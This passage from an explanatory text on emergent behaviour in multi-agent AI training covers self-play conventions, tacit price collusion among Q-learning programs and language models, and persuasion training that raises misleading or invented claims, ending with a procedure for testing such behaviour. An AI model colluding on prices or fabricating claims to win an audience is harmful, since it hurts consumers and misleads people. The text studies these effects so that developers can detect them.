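Players can also settle on a code or habit that works only between them. Suppose two players each choose left or right without talking, and each scores 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. If left happens to be slightly more common early in training, choosing left scores slightly higher on average, so training makes it more common still. In every run, the players end up matching each other perfectly. But if half the runs settle on left and half on right, players from two different runs match only half the time. With k equally good options and runs split evenly among them, they match 1/k of the time.

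Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, ran a game like this with four landmarks. Two players score 2 points if they meet at any landmark, and all four are equally good. The researchers trained five groups of four policies, each by self-play from its own random seed, and recorded where each policy usually met its copy. On average, a group covered only 2.8 of the four landmarks. In one group, all four policies chose West.

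Teiletche and colleagues describe this as collapse, but chance alone would give almost the same average. Four policies that each pick a landmark at random cover

4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴) ≈ 2.7

landmarks on average. A group of four that all agree is less likely, with a probability of 1 in 64, or about 8% for at least one such group in five. The result shows that separate seeds don't guarantee variety, but not that self-play favours particular landmarks.

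A second game gives stronger evidence of a shared bias. In Overcooked, two cooks put onions in a pot, start it, fetch a dish, scoop up the soup and serve it. Across 20 self-play policies, an average of 80% of these actions were fetching onions or putting them in the pot. The share for serving rounded to zero for every policy. The players earned a reward for each subtask, so they could score without finishing a soup. They seem to have failed to learn the whole task, rather than chosen between equally good conventions, and pooling the 20 policies would not supply the missing serving behaviour.

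Teiletche and colleagues then trained a new player with each group of frozen self-play policies and tested it with four scripted partners it had not trained with. In the landmark game, its average score was 1.60 with its training partners and 1.01 with the scripted ones. In Overcooked, the averages were 134 and 63, although they varied widely between runs. In a food-gathering game, the average did not fall (0.78 and 0.81), so self-play does not always lead to private conventions.

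An alternative, PopGen, has a language model describe different styles of play and write each one as a program. Players trained with these programs had the highest average score with unfamiliar partners in all four games tested, with an average of 121 in Overcooked. The players were small networks, and none of the tests involved people.

Language models can also form conventions. In the strictly competitive bargaining game, the two copies of GPT-3.5 learned to submit each other's share.

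### Tacit collusion

A convention can also benefit the players at someone else's expense. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. Economists usually explain it by the threat of retaliation. Suppose two shops each earn 10 a week at the competitive price and 15 at a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 20 for one week, a gain of 5. If the rival answers with a two-week price war, both shops earn 10 in those weeks, and the shop that cut its price loses 5 in each. When each later week counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the loss is worth

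0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.55

This is more than the gain of 5, so undercutting doesn't pay. A one-week price war would cost only 4.5, too little to deter it. A shop that ignores the future would always undercut.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in simple programs that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from experience. The programs consistently learned to charge high prices without communicating. The strategies behind those prices included a limited period of punishment, followed by a gradual return to cooperation.

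High prices alone don't prove that players are using such a strategy. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods in a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB had reached competitive prices, but two UCB learners stayed near the highest price allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and does not model how a rival will respond. Bichler and colleagues also cite work showing that collusion between Q-learning programs depends on their settings and on how similar they are.

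Language models can reach high prices without any training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two models set prices for competing firms. They told the models to pursue long-term profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose.

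To test the cause, Fish and colleagues reset a session to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. The main result also held for GPT-5.2 in a later version of the paper. The models reacted to each other during a session, but their weights didn't change, so they already had this tendency before the session began.

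How the market is presented to the models also affects the prices they set. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, models that were given the full price history and set a price every period could keep prices high. Models that were given only a summary of their own past profits, and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on training. In it, one language model learned through self-play to set prices for both firms. Each firm saw the last eight periods and earned its own profit. The researchers recorded 8,000 prices after 150 rounds of training. All but two were exactly the model's cost plus 0.50, and its profit was 1.05 times the competitive level.

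A second run gave the model credit only for the current period's profit, so the threat of later retaliation gave it no reason to keep prices high. It charged its cost plus 0.47 on average and earned the competitive profit. The two results are so close that the first model had almost no extra profit to lose through retaliation. Its rigid pricing might look like coordination, but is better described as a habit. A developer who does find high prices can test for collusion by forcing one player to cut its price for a single period. Retaliation followed by a return to high prices would support collusion, while no reaction would point to a habit.

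Collusion also depends on the partner. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that similar language models set prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when the models differed in patience and to 7% when one had better data. Adding competitors or using a Q-learning opponent broke up the collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not. A test that varies only the partner's size could therefore miss collusion.

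### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025) argue in *Moloch's Bargain* that competition can make models less honest. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

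GPT-4o checked the results for misleading claims. The table shows the text-feedback models. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original was above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain (points) | Misleading before (%) | Misleading after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
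| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Misleading claims rose in five of the six cases, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 posts in a test set of 1,024. Greater appeal does not always require deception, since in the last row Llama won more readers while making fewer false claims.

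El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misleading sales claims still rose, by an average of 18% relative to the original models, and populist language in the election statements also increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect therefore depends on the audience as well as the pressure to win.

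The design doesn't show that competition caused the increase. Both versions came from the same model, the audience never learned, and there was only one round of training. The setup is close to STaR with a popularity vote as the filter, and El and Zou describe the basic method that way. The study lacks a comparison with a model trained to please readers without a rival.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that comparison in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. A single model played a prosecutor in historical London trials and tried to persuade a frozen juror. It earned reward for increasing the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. With a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, which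 made these inventions easier to identify. Persuasion training can therefore increase false claims even without a rival.

Such training doesn't always have a clear effect. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps of reinforcement learning produced no statistically clear change in behaviour. This may be because the run was half as long as that of Wei and colleagues, but the tasks also differed.

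### A test procedure

Tests for emergent behaviour should start with the untrained model's scores and cover several training runs. Six tests then help separate skill from exploitation, which includes habits that work only with particular partners.

| Test | Result that indicates skill | Result that indicates exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later checkpoints | The model does well against old and new versions | It beats recent versions but loses to older ones, or works only with its neighbours |
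| Unfamiliar partners | Most of the gain remains | The gain disappears, or depends on one partner's weakness |
| Human partners | People understand the model and reach good outcomes | Deals fail, or people choose the model's answer and end up worse off |
| True labels hidden from training | Accuracy rises with the reward | The reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls |
| Language and diversity measures | Messages stay readable and tactics vary with the situation | Stock phrases, codes or one tactic appear everywhere |
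| Frozen-opponent control | Training with a learning partner gives better results on new partners | The gain appears only against the opponent from training |

When both sides of a game keep improving, it is normal for a checkpoint to lose to a later version of its opponent. In hide-and-seek, the hiders who built shelters lost to seekers who used ramps, but that doesn't show that building shelters was just a trick. Losing to an older version of the opponent is more worrying, because it is the usual sign of cycling.

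**Unfamiliar partners.** A good set of test partners includes other model families and a few scripted partners with different strategies, all chosen before training begins. Several seeds of the same training run are not enough, since they may all share a convention. Evaluators should also record the other side's score.

El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is close to the model's gain with simulated readers, so its persuasive skill carried over. But participants were asked only which pitch would make them more likely to buy. A test for exploitation also has to compare what people believe afterwards with the facts.

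**Hidden labels** should come from records or automatic checks that played no part in the reward. Asking the trained model whether its claims are true is not a substitute, because Wei and colleagues found that later checkpoints were worse at recognising invented claims. The test set also has to be large. If 1% of answers are misleading, a thousand answers will include only about ten such cases, so a difference of three or four could be chance.

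Counting different words or movements can overstate variety, so it is more useful to count distinct strategies. Teiletche and colleagues give the example of two cooks who take different routes through the kitchen while both only carry onions. To check whether the players have developed a private code, a developer can have another model paraphrase each message before the partner reads it. If the meaning stays the same but the score drops sharply, the players were probably relying on something other than the meaning.

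The frozen-opponent control repeats the training from the same starting model, with the same number of updates, but keeps the other player fixed. If the behaviour still appears, it did not need mutual adaptation. If it appears only when both players learn, and does so in several runs, it meets the definition of emergence. Whether it is also a skill depends on the results with unfamiliar partners.

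An invented example shows how to read the results together. Three models learn a bargaining game in which the best equal deal gives each side 6 points. Models A and B train by self-play, while C trains against a frozen copy of the starting model. Each cell gives the model's own average score, then its partner's.

| Model (invented data) | Copy of itself | Checkpoint from 100 steps earlier | Starting model | Unfamiliar models | People |
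|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 / 3.0 | – | 3.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| A | 6.0 / 6.0 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| B | 5.5 / 5.5 | 5.3 / 5.2 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| C | 3.0 / 3.0 | 3.5 / 2.5 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 3.5 / 2.5 | 3.0 / 2.5 |

A has the best self-play score but does worse than the starting model with partners from outside its own run. It has learned a private convention, and a developer who looked only at self-play would choose it. B's results indicate skill. It scores slightly lower than A in self-play but keeps nearly all of its gain with outside partners, and those partners also do better with B than they did with the starting model.

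C has learned to exploit one opponent. It scores 8 points against the starting model, whose own score falls from 3 to 2, but with anyone else it barely improves on the starting model's score. Comparing self-play with unfamiliar partners would miss this, because C does slightly better with strangers than with itself. The comparison has to be between a model's score with its training partner and its score with unfamiliar partners. That gap is 4.5 points for both A and C, and 0.5 for B. The training partner's score then distinguishes A's failure from C's, since A's partner also gains points while C's loses them.
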